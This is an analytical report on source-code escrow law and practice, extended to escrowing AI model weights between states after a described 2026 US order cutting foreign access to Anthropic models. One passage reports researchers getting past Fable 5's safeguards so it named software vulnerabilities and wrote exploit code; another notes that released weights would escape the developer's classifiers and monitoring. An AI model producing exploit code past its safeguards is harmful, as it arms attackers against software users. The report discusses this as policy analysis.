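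The bankruptcy judge had given a second reason, that cancelling the licences would be "manifestly contrary" to American public policy, but Niemeyer rested his decision on the balancing test. That makes the ruling easier to distinguish, because a judge has to weigh the facts again in each case. *In re Qimonda AG*, a law firm alert on Mondaq, noted that the ruling was the only appeal-court decision on the question and that other courts might confine it to similar facts.

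A software licensee could make much the same argument if it had built a hospital's records or a factory's controls around one program. Its case would be weaker if it could install a replacement in a month. An escrow licensee also still has to get the source code from somebody, whereas the chip makers already had everything required to make their chips and needed Jaffé only not to sue them.

### Where the vendor, the agent and the code are

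Suppose the medical laboratory is in Ohio, its vendor is in Munich, and the escrow agent keeps the code in Manchester. If the vendor becomes insolvent, its administrator will decide under German law whether to perform the licence. If the administrator then asks an American court for control of the vendor's US copyright, the laboratory can rely on *Jaffé* and ask for section 365(n) protection. But a judge in Ohio cannot easily make an agent in Manchester hand over the code, so the laboratory may also need an order from an English court. It could win the right to use the program in the United States while still waiting for the source code from England.

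The laboratory would be better off with an American agent that stored the code in the United States. A court there could give the agent orders directly, and the administrator would probably need that court's help to recover the deposit. The vendor may resist. Conley and Bryan observed in 1985 that foreign vendors might insist on keeping code at home to protect their trade secrets, while foreign customers wanted it nearby for access. Some parties chose a third country, hoping to avoid government interference. Conley and Bryan also warned that restrictions on moving data across borders could affect a release. The laboratory should therefore check that the code may lawfully leave the country where the agent keeps it.

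Moving the deposit has less effect within the EU. Under the EU's Insolvency Regulation, the law of the country where a company has its main centre of business generally governs how insolvency affects its contracts. The Regulation treats a copyright as located where its owner has its registered office or habitual residence. If the agent moved the code from Munich to Paris, German law would still decide whether the administrator could refuse to perform the licence.

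Choosing a favourable law in the contract does not guarantee enforcement either. Ontario Hydro's contract chose Ontario law, but an American bankruptcy judge applied American bankruptcy law to its claim. English courts may give the parties' choice more weight. In a 2014 High Court case, the administrator of Pan Ocean, an insolvent Korean shipping company, tried to stop a Brazilian customer from terminating an English-law contract on the ground of insolvency. He argued that Korean law made the termination clause void. The judge refused to apply the Korean rule, although the court had recognised the Korean proceedings. An English court may therefore enforce an English-law clause even if courts in the vendor's country would hold it void.

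### Whether the right existed before the collapse

The three systems use different tests, but each test depends in some form on whether the licensee's right was fixed before the vendor became insolvent or arose because of the insolvency. The table assumes that the licensee holds a present but conditional right to the code, not just a promise of one.

| What triggers the release | England | Germany | United States |
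|---|---|---|---|
| The insolvency filing alone | May work in a good-faith commercial agreement | Doubtful without a legitimate reason for the clause | Disputed, and the trustee has the better argument on the text |
| Support that failed before the filing | Outside the anti-deprivation rule if the release also came first | Good claim under the 2005 judgment | Strong claim unless the trustee cures the failure, but the stay may apply |
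| Support that fails after the filing | Unsettled | Good claim if the code existed when proceedings opened | Strong claim if the trustee does not cure the failure, but the stay may apply |

The wording that works best in American contracts, a present right to the code conditional on a failure of support, therefore also suits a licensee that does not know where its vendor will become insolvent. In England especially, a release completed before the insolvency is much safer than one requested afterwards.

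## How often is code released, and can the licensee use it?

A licensee that wins the right to the code still needs a working deposit and people who can use it. Few figures exist on either point, and nearly all of them come from Iron Mountain, which sold both escrow accounts and tests of their contents.

### How many accounts end in release

In May 2008 a listener to a webcast for company lawyers asked what percentage of escrow accounts "are ultimately triggered". John Boruvka, a vice-president at Iron Mountain, said 10 to 15 per cent (transcript in Association of Corporate Counsel, *Attorney Best Practices for Minimizing Risk for Technology Licensees & Licensors*, 2008). He was speaking from memory and gave neither a count nor a period. The question suggests a rate over the whole life of an agreement. If he meant an annual rate, about two-thirds or more of agreements would end in release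 within ten years, which is hard to believe.

His colleague Frank Bruno had spoken at an earlier webcast, the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Implementing a Best Practice Technology Escrow Program for Your Organization's IP* (2006). Bruno reported 61 per cent more release requests in the 2000s, counting only up to 2005, than in the 1990s. He attributed much of the rise to growth in software licensing, so the figure doesn't show that any given account had become more likely to end in release. Newer figures do not seem to be public, though Escode could presumably produce them. It now includes Iron Mountain's escrow business and, according to TDR Capital, has over 9,000 customers.

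Escrow companies largely agree on why releases happen. Bruno ranked loss of support first, closure of the business second (22 per cent of requests) and bankruptcy third. Two years later, Boruvka gave the same order and guessed that loss of support accounted for 30 or 40 per cent of releases. Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) also puts lack of support first, but adds that bankruptcy was the leading cause at the end of the dot-com boom.

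In an August 2008 survey of 174 readers of CIO magazine and 35 Iron Mountain customers and prospects, the most common reason for using escrow was that the vendor might go out of business. Iron Mountain sponsored the survey, which IDG Research Services' *How to Minimize Risk with a Software Vendor 'Prenup'* (2016) reports. A licensee that therefore lists only insolvency as a release condition will leave out the most common ground for release.

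### How many deposits are incomplete

Bruno said in 2006 that Iron Mountain had found that 66 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete. It could not compile 92 per cent of them without more help from the developer, and half needed major help. There were no build instructions in 38 per cent, and 28 per cent had corrupt media or missing files. He said these were Iron Mountain's figures, not the industry's.

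Later figures are hard to reconcile with these. Boruvka said in 2008 that 97.4 per cent of analysed deposits lacked the necessary build information. Iron Mountain's press release *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) repeated the 66 and 92 per cent figures unchanged, so it was probably not reporting a new count. Escode's *Enterprise escrow best practices report*, an undated Iron Mountain document, puts the share of incomplete deposits at "over 76 percent". In a supplier directory, Iron Mountain cited unnamed "studies" that found 80 to 90 per cent.

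None of these sources defines "incomplete" precisely, so a deposit that lacks one compiler's version number might count the same as one that lacks half its files. Bruno's figure for deposits needing major help, 50 per cent, is therefore probably the most informative, because a licensee would struggle to use those deposits if the vendor had gone.

The figures also cover only deposits that somebody sent for testing. In Escode's undated interview *IDG research*, Boruvka said that Iron Mountain tested about half of its deposits. The untested half could be better, if licensees mostly pay to test their most complicated programs, or worse, because a vendor that expects a test has more reason to prepare the deposit properly.

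Escrow companies sell the tests, so they have a strong interest in reporting high failure rates. Testing brought in £23.5 million of Escode's £66.5 million revenue in the year to September 2025, according to NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025). No independent count of failures appears to exist. The general finding is still believable, since programmers easily overlook a tool that has been on their own computers for years, and Bruno blamed human error more than bad faith. Out-Law, which does not sell tests, also advises regular testing.

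### What a usable deposit holds

After a release, the licensee has to read the files, recreate the developer's working environment, compile the source code, install the result and run it, according to Escode's *What you need to know about the software escrow release process*. If anything needed for one of these steps is missing, the licensee may be unable to continue.

Components from other companies often cause such gaps. Suppose the medical laboratory's program prints barcodes with a component that the vendor licensed from a supplier. The vendor may lack the component's source code or the right to deposit it. *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* recommends that the vendor negotiate that right with the supplier. If the supplier refuses, the laboratory may be able to buy support from it directly, since the supplier may still be in business after the vendor fails. The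 laboratory's licence should then let it show the vendor's code to the supplier.

According to the same article, the vendor need not deposit tools that anyone can buy, as long as the deposit lists the exact versions. But old versions disappear from the market, so depositing the tools as well is safer for a program with a long life, if their licences allow it. If the vendor insists on encrypting the deposit, the licensee can hold the keys. The escrow agent should first test a copy of the keys, because a licensee that discovers a bad key after the vendor has closed may have no way to get another. The agent should then destroy the copy.

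Bruno found that many deposits lacked the names and home addresses of the engineers who knew the program. He thought vendors had little reason to withhold them, since engineers from a failed company would probably be looking for work. But Štorha points out that licences usually forbid the licensee to recruit the vendor's staff. Unless the contract lifts that ban when the code is released, the names may be of little use.

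### Testing the deposit

EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* describes the two cheapest tests in the table below, and Escode's *Depositing documentation* describes the other three.

| Test | What the tester does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File listing | Records each file's name, size, type and digital fingerprint | The files may not compile |
| Deposit analysis | Reviews the documents, source code and third-party components | The instructions may contain errors that only a build would reveal |
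| Build in the vendor's environment | Compiles the program on the vendor's systems | Those systems may hold a tool that is missing from the deposit |
| Independent build | Compiles the program in a clean environment | The result may differ from the program the licensee uses |
| Independent build and replication | Rebuilds the whole production environment | The next version may need something new |

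Only the last two tests come close to what the licensee would face alone. Even in those tests, the tester should run sample data through the rebuilt program, as Boruvka recommended. The laboratory could enter data from a thousand old blood samples and check that every label carries the right name.

EscrowTech charges $295 for a file listing. In 2006 Bruno put the cost of an escrow with a tested deposit at $7,000 to $15,000. As a cheaper alternative to a full test, Štorha suggests having an independent contractor watch the vendor prepare the deposit. Overly and Karlyn's checklist in *Source Code Escrow Agreements* would have the vendor pay for the test if the deposit fails, which gives the vendor a reason to get it right the first time.

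In the 2008 survey, 47 per cent of respondents whose agreements included testing were very or extremely confident that they could run the software properly without the vendor, compared with 21 per cent of other respondents. The survey did not measure whether either group could actually do so.

The failure rates also predate AI agents that can read unfamiliar code and try to build it. Codekeeper's *Source code escrow* now advertises "Agentic Verification". Such agents should make testing cheaper and poorly documented deposits easier to repair, but they cannot supply a key or file missing from the deposit.

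### Keeping the deposit current

A licensee that runs version 8 may have little use for even a perfect copy of version 6 from two years earlier. The licensee would have to go back to the older program, which may not read its current data, or reconstruct the changes made since. The contract should therefore require the vendor to deposit the source code for every version the licensee installs, including any customisation made for that licensee.

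A duty to update the deposit does little if nobody checks compliance. *The Purpose of Software Escrow* suggests that the agent notify the licensee of every deposit, so that a licensee that installs a new version and receives no notice knows something is wrong. Bruno advised the licensee to compare the deposit with its running version whenever the annual maintenance invoice arrives, and to withhold payment until the two match. The contract needs to permit withholding the fee, or doing so could put the licensee in breach.

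Automatic deposits solve much of the problem. Escode's *Software Escrow Intelligent Depositing* describes a service that copies each update from the online repositories where programmers store their work. This keeps the deposit current but not necessarily complete, because passwords, build machines and licensed tools are often outside the repository. A major new version still needs its own test.

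### Software that runs on the vendor's servers

Escrow developed for programs that licensees installed on their own computers. Such a program normally keeps running for a while after the vendor stops supporting it. As Boruvka put it, a licensee that uses software over the internet has no source code, no object code and no data. If the vendor's servers stop, the licensee immediately loses the use of the program and its data.

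The deposit for hosted software must therefore include the working program, its configuration, the access credentials and a recent copy of the licensee's data. Somebody also has to provide servers to run it on. The vendor's backups may not help, because they often mix many customers' data, and the vendor cannot hand over one customer's data without exposing the rest.

The Common Application, a non-profit through which students apply to colleges, dealt with this by dividing the material. Iron Mountain held the source code in one account and the object code in another, each with its own release conditions, and a data centre kept a continuous copy of only the Common Application's data. This design is sensible because the object code reveals much less than the source code, so a vendor can more easily accept releasing it after a short outage and releasing the source code only after a lasting failure.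 Boruvka conceded that the separation was easier because the system was custom-built.

### What the licensee may do with the code

*The Purpose of Software Escrow* describes the licensee's basic right after a release as permission to modify the source code for maintenance, compile it and use the result as before. The licensee should hold this right from the day the contract is signed, in case the vendor goes bankrupt.

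A right only to maintain the software is often too narrow. If the law changes and the laboratory must print an extra code on every label, the vendor's lawyer could argue that this is a new feature rather than maintenance. A licensee that expects to use the program for years needs an express right to update and enhance it, and a company that resells the program also needs a right to distribute it. Boruvka described a publisher whose software supplier ran out of money. The publisher obtained the source code, hired engineers from the failed company, continued developing the product and sold it. A right limited to internal maintenance would not have allowed this.

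The right to give released code to contractors may matter most. Jason Anderman, a lawyer at the medical technology company Becton Dickinson, said at the 2008 webcast that his employer had over 900 IT staff, but that none of them could work with the source code of much of the software it licensed. He therefore insisted on this right, subject to strict confidentiality, and said that almost every vendor agreed except the very dominant ones. The judge in FilmFlex read a similar right into the duty to deliver up the code, but a licensee cannot count on another judge doing so.

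Confidentiality clauses can also prevent licensees from helping each other. If a vendor with 40 customers closes, the customers could share the cost of a few programmers or pay the vendor's former employees to support the product for all of them. EscrowTech recommends expressly allowing this kind of cooperation. Otherwise, each licensee may have to hire its own programmers to fix the same fault.

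The right to use the source code normally lasts as long as the original licence, including renewals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014). This suits a perpetual licence, but a licensee with eight months left on a three-year licence might spend most of that time learning the code. It therefore needs a right to renew without the consent of the vendor, which may no longer exist.

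Licensees have to settle all this at the start. Escode warns that the escrow agreement ends on release and that it is too late by then to ask for missing material.

So the laboratory could win its arbitration, receive a complete and current deposit, and still be unable to correct a label. It employs no programmers, its licence bars contractors, and another clause forbids it from hiring the only engineer who knows the program.

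### Whether escrow is worth having

Štorha concludes that escrow is not a viable protection against a vendor's bankruptcy because of the automatic stay, the ban on ipso facto clauses and the trustee's power to sell the code. These obstacles are real, but they arise only if the vendor enters formal proceedings. Bruno observed that small developers often close without filing because filing costs money. No stay then applies, and the code is released when the vendor doesn't respond. If loss of support is the most common ground for release, many other releases must also involve vendors that are not bankrupt.

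Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argued more broadly that licensees may not need escrow at all, because software has a short life, releases are infrequent, open-source programs are spreading, and escrow agents accept too little liability. Software's short life is a strong reason to forgo escrow for a cheap standard program, which the licensee would soon replace anyway, but a weak one for a custom system that would take years to rebuild. The infrequency of releases proves little by itself, because it can be sensible to insure against a rare loss such as a fire.

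Others suspect that customers use escrow out of habit. Law360's *Source Code Escrow* (2008) is subtitled "Are You Following The Herd?", and some evidence supports the suspicion. Only 31 per cent of respondents to that year's survey had a process for deciding which software needed escrow, and JPMorgan Chase's policy in 2006 was to put all the software it used in production into escrow. Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to consider going without escrow if they lack the expertise to maintain the code or could move to another product.

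As a rough calculation, suppose an escrow account costs $2,000 a year for five years, has a 10 per cent chance of ending in release, and holds an untested deposit with a 30 per cent chance of being usable. The escrow breaks even only if usable code saves the licensee about $333,000. If $10,000 of testing raises the chance of a usable deposit to 80 per cent, the break-even saving falls to $250,000, even though the total cost doubles. The percentages are guesses, but they show why skipping the test can be a false economy. Escrow would have been well worth buying for a food-service company Bruno mentioned, which spent $15 million replacing ten critical applications after their vendors disappeared.

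This calculation leaves out bargaining power, which may be escrow's main benefit. Boruvka said that the best escrow was one the licensee only threatened to use, and that requests to Iron Mountain probably ended in a settlement more often than in a release. This is plausible, because a vendor that wants to keep its code secret has a good reason to fix the fault to avoid a release. But Iron Mountain sells escrow, Boruvka admitted that it did not measure this, and nobody else seems to have done so.

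Such a threat also works only if the vendor is still in business and believes the licensee could manage without its help. A vendor has much less to fear from a release if it knows that the deposit will not compile or that the licensee has nobody to work on the code. A tested deposit and a right to use contractors therefore strengthen the licensee's position even if it never requests the code.

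## What changes when the escrowed material is AI weights and the parties are states?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July. During those 19 days Anthropic was solvent, still supported both models and wanted its customers back, so an escrow agreement with the usual release conditions would probably not have released the weights to a foreign customer.

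### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that this partner programme had opened to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, only on 2 June.

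The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

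The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the order. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department used that risk to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

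An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic says the model was Fable 5 and the company was Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also judge that the stated reason was exaggerated. As a further reason, the official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own systems, a condition that no foreign customer could have done anything to meet.

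American organisations got Mythos back first. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" in a letter (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When Lutnick lifted the controls on both models four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners. In return for the end of the controls, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The German broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

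Outsiders had little influence on this. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) who could restore access, by what criteria and how soon. The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane say in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that it dropped the case once access returned. So no court has decided whether the order was lawful.

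People abroad worried less about the model's dangers than about their dependence on the United States, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans overreacted. He thinks the administration panicked about an alleged security flaw and used the only means it had, and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could find less self-destructive ways. He may well be right about the motive, but a cybersecurity agency that loses its best tool overnight is equally exposed either way.

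### How the two settings compare

Suppose one country, the *supplier state*, is home to a developer that deposits its model weights, and another, the *recipient state*, is to receive them if it loses access. The main differences from an ordinary software escrow are these:

| | Software escrow | Escrow of weights between states |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cause of loss | The vendor abandons the program or fails | The supplier state's government forbids access |
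| Who opposes release | The vendor or its trustee | The government, even if the developer is willing |
| Who can overrule them | An arbitrator or a court | Perhaps nobody, unless the supplier state has accepted a tribunal |
| Statutory protection | Section 365(n), in a US bankruptcy | None against the supplier state |
| Remedy for a wrongful release | An order to return the code, and damages | Mostly diplomatic |
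| What the recipient needs to use the deposit | Programmers and build tools | AI chips, electricity and engineers |

In a commercial escrow, the vendor owns the code, deposits it and decides whether to object to its release. When the parties are states, those powers are divided between the developer and its government. In June, Anthropic wanted to restore access and the government would not let it. If an escrow agreement had required Anthropic to sign joint instructions, as the English court required Piksel to do for FilmFlex, Anthropic might have signed willingly and the weights would still not have been released. An agreement between only the developer and the recipient state therefore leaves out the developer's government, the party most likely to prevent the release.

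If the developer went bankrupt, much of the American law on escrow would apply as usual. Weights kept secret should qualify as a trade secret, so a recipient state with a present licence could probably invoke section 365(n) against the developer's trustee. But that section restrains only the trustee and does not waive export licence requirements.

When a software vendor closes, nobody gains a reason to keep the code from its customers. In June, the American government's belief that foreigners could misuse the model would have made a release necessary, but it was also the government's reason for refusing one. A government that will not let foreigners query a model through a monitored service is unlikely to let them have the weights. Escrow would work better where the supplier state had a weaker motive for withholding access, such as pressure in a trade dispute, or where access lapsed through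 neglect.

A recipient state that was refused the weights would have few legal options. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The two states could agree in advance to arbitration, and ignoring an award would embarrass the supplier state. But an arbitral tribunal cannot hold a foreign government in contempt, as a court can a vendor's directors.

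### Export control as a bar to release

For most of 2025 and 2026 the United States had a rule on model weights that it did not enforce. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, classified as 4E091. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule. A year later GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, noted that the rule was still in legal effect.

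That ended on 19 November 2026, when a new interim rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore no longer has a standing control written specifically for model weights, so depositing them abroad is easier than it was a month earlier.

This offers little reassurance, because the June order did not rely on that control. The department can still send a developer a letter, and the June letter took effect at once. The legal objections to that letter would also be weaker if a similar one were used to block a release from escrow. Mayer Brown mainly questions whether letting a foreigner use a model remotely counts as an export, and sending the foreigner a copy of the weights looks far more like one.

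Moving the deposit does not clearly avoid the problem either. The June order applied to exports, to re-exports from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a country. If an agent in Zurich held American weights for Brazil, sending them to Brasília could be a re-export. If the agent were in Brasília, handing them to the Brazilian government could be a transfer within Brazil. Even a handover in Washington might need a licence, because American law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export".

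Location affects what the supplier state can do in practice. It can send officials to a vault on its own territory, but it can only threaten an agent abroad with penalties. An agent with American customers would take that threat seriously. Choosing a third country, as some parties to software escrows did in the 1980s, would therefore help only if the agent had little business in the supplier state.

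An escrow agent would be unwise to rely on official advice about cloud computing to argue that the developer is the real exporter and so escape liability. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the closest advice, two opinions from 2009 and 2011. According to the 2009 opinion, a company that rents out computing power is not the exporter when its customer creates technology on those computers and sends it abroad. The 2011 opinion reached a similar view of technology that users download from a cloud network. In both cases the customer makes the transfer, whereas an escrow agent holds the file, decides whether the paperwork is in order and hands the file over.

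Standard escrow forms already make release subject to export law. Iron Mountain's form includes an export certificate, which a foreign government could not truthfully have signed for Fable 5 on 13 June. The agent would therefore have been right to refuse release, even without an objection from the vendor.

### Security exceptions in treaties

A treaty could commit the supplier state to permit the release, but many treaties let a state set aside its obligations when its security is at stake. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations.

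A security exception in an escrow treaty could freeze a release to which the recipient is otherwise entitled, as the automatic stay can in a US bankruptcy. The stay is milder because a bankruptcy judge can lift it. A security exception normally has no time limit, and the state that invokes it also decides when the danger has passed, just as Lutnick both imposed and lifted the June order.

States disagree about how far a tribunal may review such a decision. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that it could examine whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and left Russia wide discretion over its response. The United States maintains that each state alone judges its own security needs, and in 2022 it cited this view when it rejected panel rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. If the supplier state took this view of an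 escrow treaty, its promise to release the weights would give the recipient state little protection in the situation it feared.

A treaty could omit or limit the exception. But the supplier state would then be promising to hand over a powerful technology even if it came to see the recipient as a threat, and few governments would promise that to anyone but a very close ally.

### Weights as a deposit

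AI weights are in some ways simpler to deposit than source code, but difficulties arise after the deposit. Weights do not need to be compiled, and a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

#### Nobody can take them back

A software licensee that receives code by mistake is still subject to a court's orders, but a state that receives weights can copy them, run them on machines with no outside connection, and refuse to discuss it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* gives offline use as one reason China values possessing weights, since its government and military can then run the models beyond the reach of any foreign provider.

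The June episode shows how much harm a hasty release could do. Under a trigger like ICANN's 24-hour limits for some registry services, a foreign government would have been entitled to Fable 5's weights on the evening of 13 June. The service came back less than three weeks later, but the supplier state would have permanently lost control of the weights.

Release would also remove many of the safeguards. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 partly because it has *classifiers*, separate and smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also monitors how people use the model. The recipient could switch off any classifiers included in the deposit, and Anthropic's monitoring would not cover the recipient's copy. Although some refusals are trained into the model itself, a supplier state would have to assume that releasing the weights of Fable 5 meant releasing something close to Mythos 5.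 It would probably object to that much more strongly than to restoring the public service.

The deposit creates a danger even if nobody requests it, because every additional copy is another target for thieves. Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written before the June order, warns that many countries outside the United States have not begun to think about securing their data centres against the theft of weights. Software escrow agents protect trade secrets from competitors, but an agent holding frontier weights would have to keep out foreign intelligence services, which would cost far more than the few thousand dollars a year charged for a software account.

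#### They lose their lead within months

Old weights keep working. A model that summarises medical records well in January will do it equally well in December, so an old deposit may be good enough for that kind of work.

In cybersecurity, the models a recipient state needs depend on the models everyone else has. Leicht puts the fastest followers, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, six to nine months behind the leading American models. A recipient state that waited nine months for its weights, as the medical laboratory did for its code in the contested example, could find that models of similar ability were already free to download. Even if the release took one month, the state's advantage over those followers would last five to eight months, or less if the deposit was already out of date when access stopped.

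Deposits would have to be much more frequent than the quarterly ones common in software escrow, or at least come with every new model. They would also stop at the cutoff, because an order forbidding the release would presumably forbid further deposits.

#### They need a great deal of computing power

A company can usually run released software on the computers it already has. Frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and each additional user adds to the load. Leicht reports that Anthropic itself was so short of computing power that it sought capacity in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI.

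Few recipient states have much AI computing capacity to spare. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's total, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). How much capacity a state needs depends on how it wants to use the model. Checking the national power grid's software for flaws might take a modest cluster, while replacing a service that millions of people use at work would take more capacity than most governments have.

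The supplier state may also control the chips needed to run the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries. It exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters, provided they file reports. Brazil might therefore find it easiest to run released weights in a data centre owned by an American company, which would have to obey further US government orders. An escrow that covers the weights but not the means of running them could leave the recipient state as dependent on the supplier as before.

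### Other ways to secure access

There seems to be no detailed public plan for holding one state's AI weights in escrow for another, though an obscure one may exist. Leicht's piece and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's are both about losing access to foreign models, but neither mentions escrow as a remedy. The published debate is mostly about three other remedies.

#### Negotiated access

Reiners proposes that the United States simply guarantee its allies access to American AI, which it has so far declined to do. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made such a guarantee his first request when he went to Washington to sign up to an American-led supply chain alliance, but he did not get even an informal one. The G7 countries have discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the US executive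 order of June 2026 already includes plans for the American government to get an exclusive preview of new models, ahead of any partner.

Leicht proposes making the guarantee costly to break. An ally would offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres on its territory, and in return the companies would promise by contract always to supply the ally with their best models. If a company broke the promise, the ally could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If the US government ordered a company to break the promise, the whole industry would lobby against the order.

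This handles enforcement better than escrow does, because the ally holds something of value and does not need a court. It also puts computing power on the ally's territory. Its weakness is that a contract with a company does not bind the company's government. The June order cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The great cost to one of America's leading AI companies did not prevent the order, though it may have helped shorten it.

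#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A state that has saved a copy needs no release condition, agent or treaty. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are published. Reiners considers Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. Leicht, however, estimates a lag of six to nine months. Anthropic's tests partly support Reiners's view, because Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced everything in Amazon's report.

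Escrowed weights are worth having only while they are better than the open weights the recipient state can download for free. For ordinary office work, they may seldom be better. The argument for escrow is strongest for the few uses where being half a year behind could matter a great deal, such as finding flaws in critical software before attackers do. Open weights also leave the recipient state dependent on foreign developers for the next version, since a company that publishes this year's model does not have to publish next year's.

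#### Joint development

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. Members would pool chips, electricity, researchers and data, and each would have guaranteed access to the result. Members would also have a say in how the model was trained and tested, which neither escrow nor negotiated access provides. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think having that say matters because Mythos 5, which Europe had been anxious to get back, showed alarming behaviour in cybersecurity tests reported in July. A state that received such a model from escrow would also receive its faults, without the people who knew how to correct them.

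The obstacle is scale. Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. New techniques for spreading one training run across several countries would let members pool their capacity, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of them on the largest models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also calls a collective effort crucial, while Leicht is confident that middle powers cannot solve the problem today by building their own frontier systems.

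Joint development would therefore take years to replace what Europe lost in one evening in June. Escrow could in principle cover part of that time. Both approaches would need much of the same equipment, because data centres that the partners built to train their own model could also run an escrowed one.

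## How could a release condition for AI weights be worded to avoid the known failures?

No state is known to hold another state's AI weights in escrow, so advice on wording the release condition has to come from commercial contracts and is untested in this setting. Courts could enforce those contracts, but careful wording alone can't force a supplier state to keep its promise. It can remove the arguments that have delayed or defeated commercial releases, so that a state that still refused to release the weights would plainly be breaking its promise.

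### Define the loss, not its cause

A release condition should describe what the recipient state has lost and leave out the reason. In American software contracts, leaving out the reason helps to avoid the ban on ipso facto clauses. It matters more between states, because the reason is likely to be secret or disputed. For example, Anthropic says the directive of 12 June gave no details of the government's security concern.

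A government can also restrict a model without issuing an order. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June after the administration asked it to. If a contract required release of the weights only when the supplier's government "prohibits" the service, a developer that withdrew a model on request could argue that the government had not prohibited it.

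Nuclear officials faced a similar problem in 2009, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, was planning a reserve of reactor fuel. Under the draft, a country could draw on the reserve if its supply failed "for reasons not related to technical or commercial considerations". In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former deputy head of the agency, doubted that its head could judge this. He pointed out that the agency did not know the terms of private fuel contracts, and that arbitrators could take months or years to decide whether someone had broken one.

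The supplier will reasonably want exceptions for losses the recipient causes, for instance by not paying. These exceptions make the condition depend again on the cause of the loss, so they should be few and easy to prove with a document such as a bank statement or a published decree.

Even a well-drafted condition of this kind would not help a country that the developer left out of a limited release like that of GPT-5.6, because a state cannot lose a model it never had. A recipient worried about this needs a separate promise that it will receive new models within a fixed time of their release in the developer's home country.

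### Keep one list and one forum

FilmFlex had to go to court partly because its two contracts listed different release conditions, and Amazon's request for Exari's code stalled because the two contracts involved named different forums. States could easily repeat both mistakes, because their arrangement would probably need a treaty, a deposit agreement with the developer, a contract with the escrow agent and an export licence.

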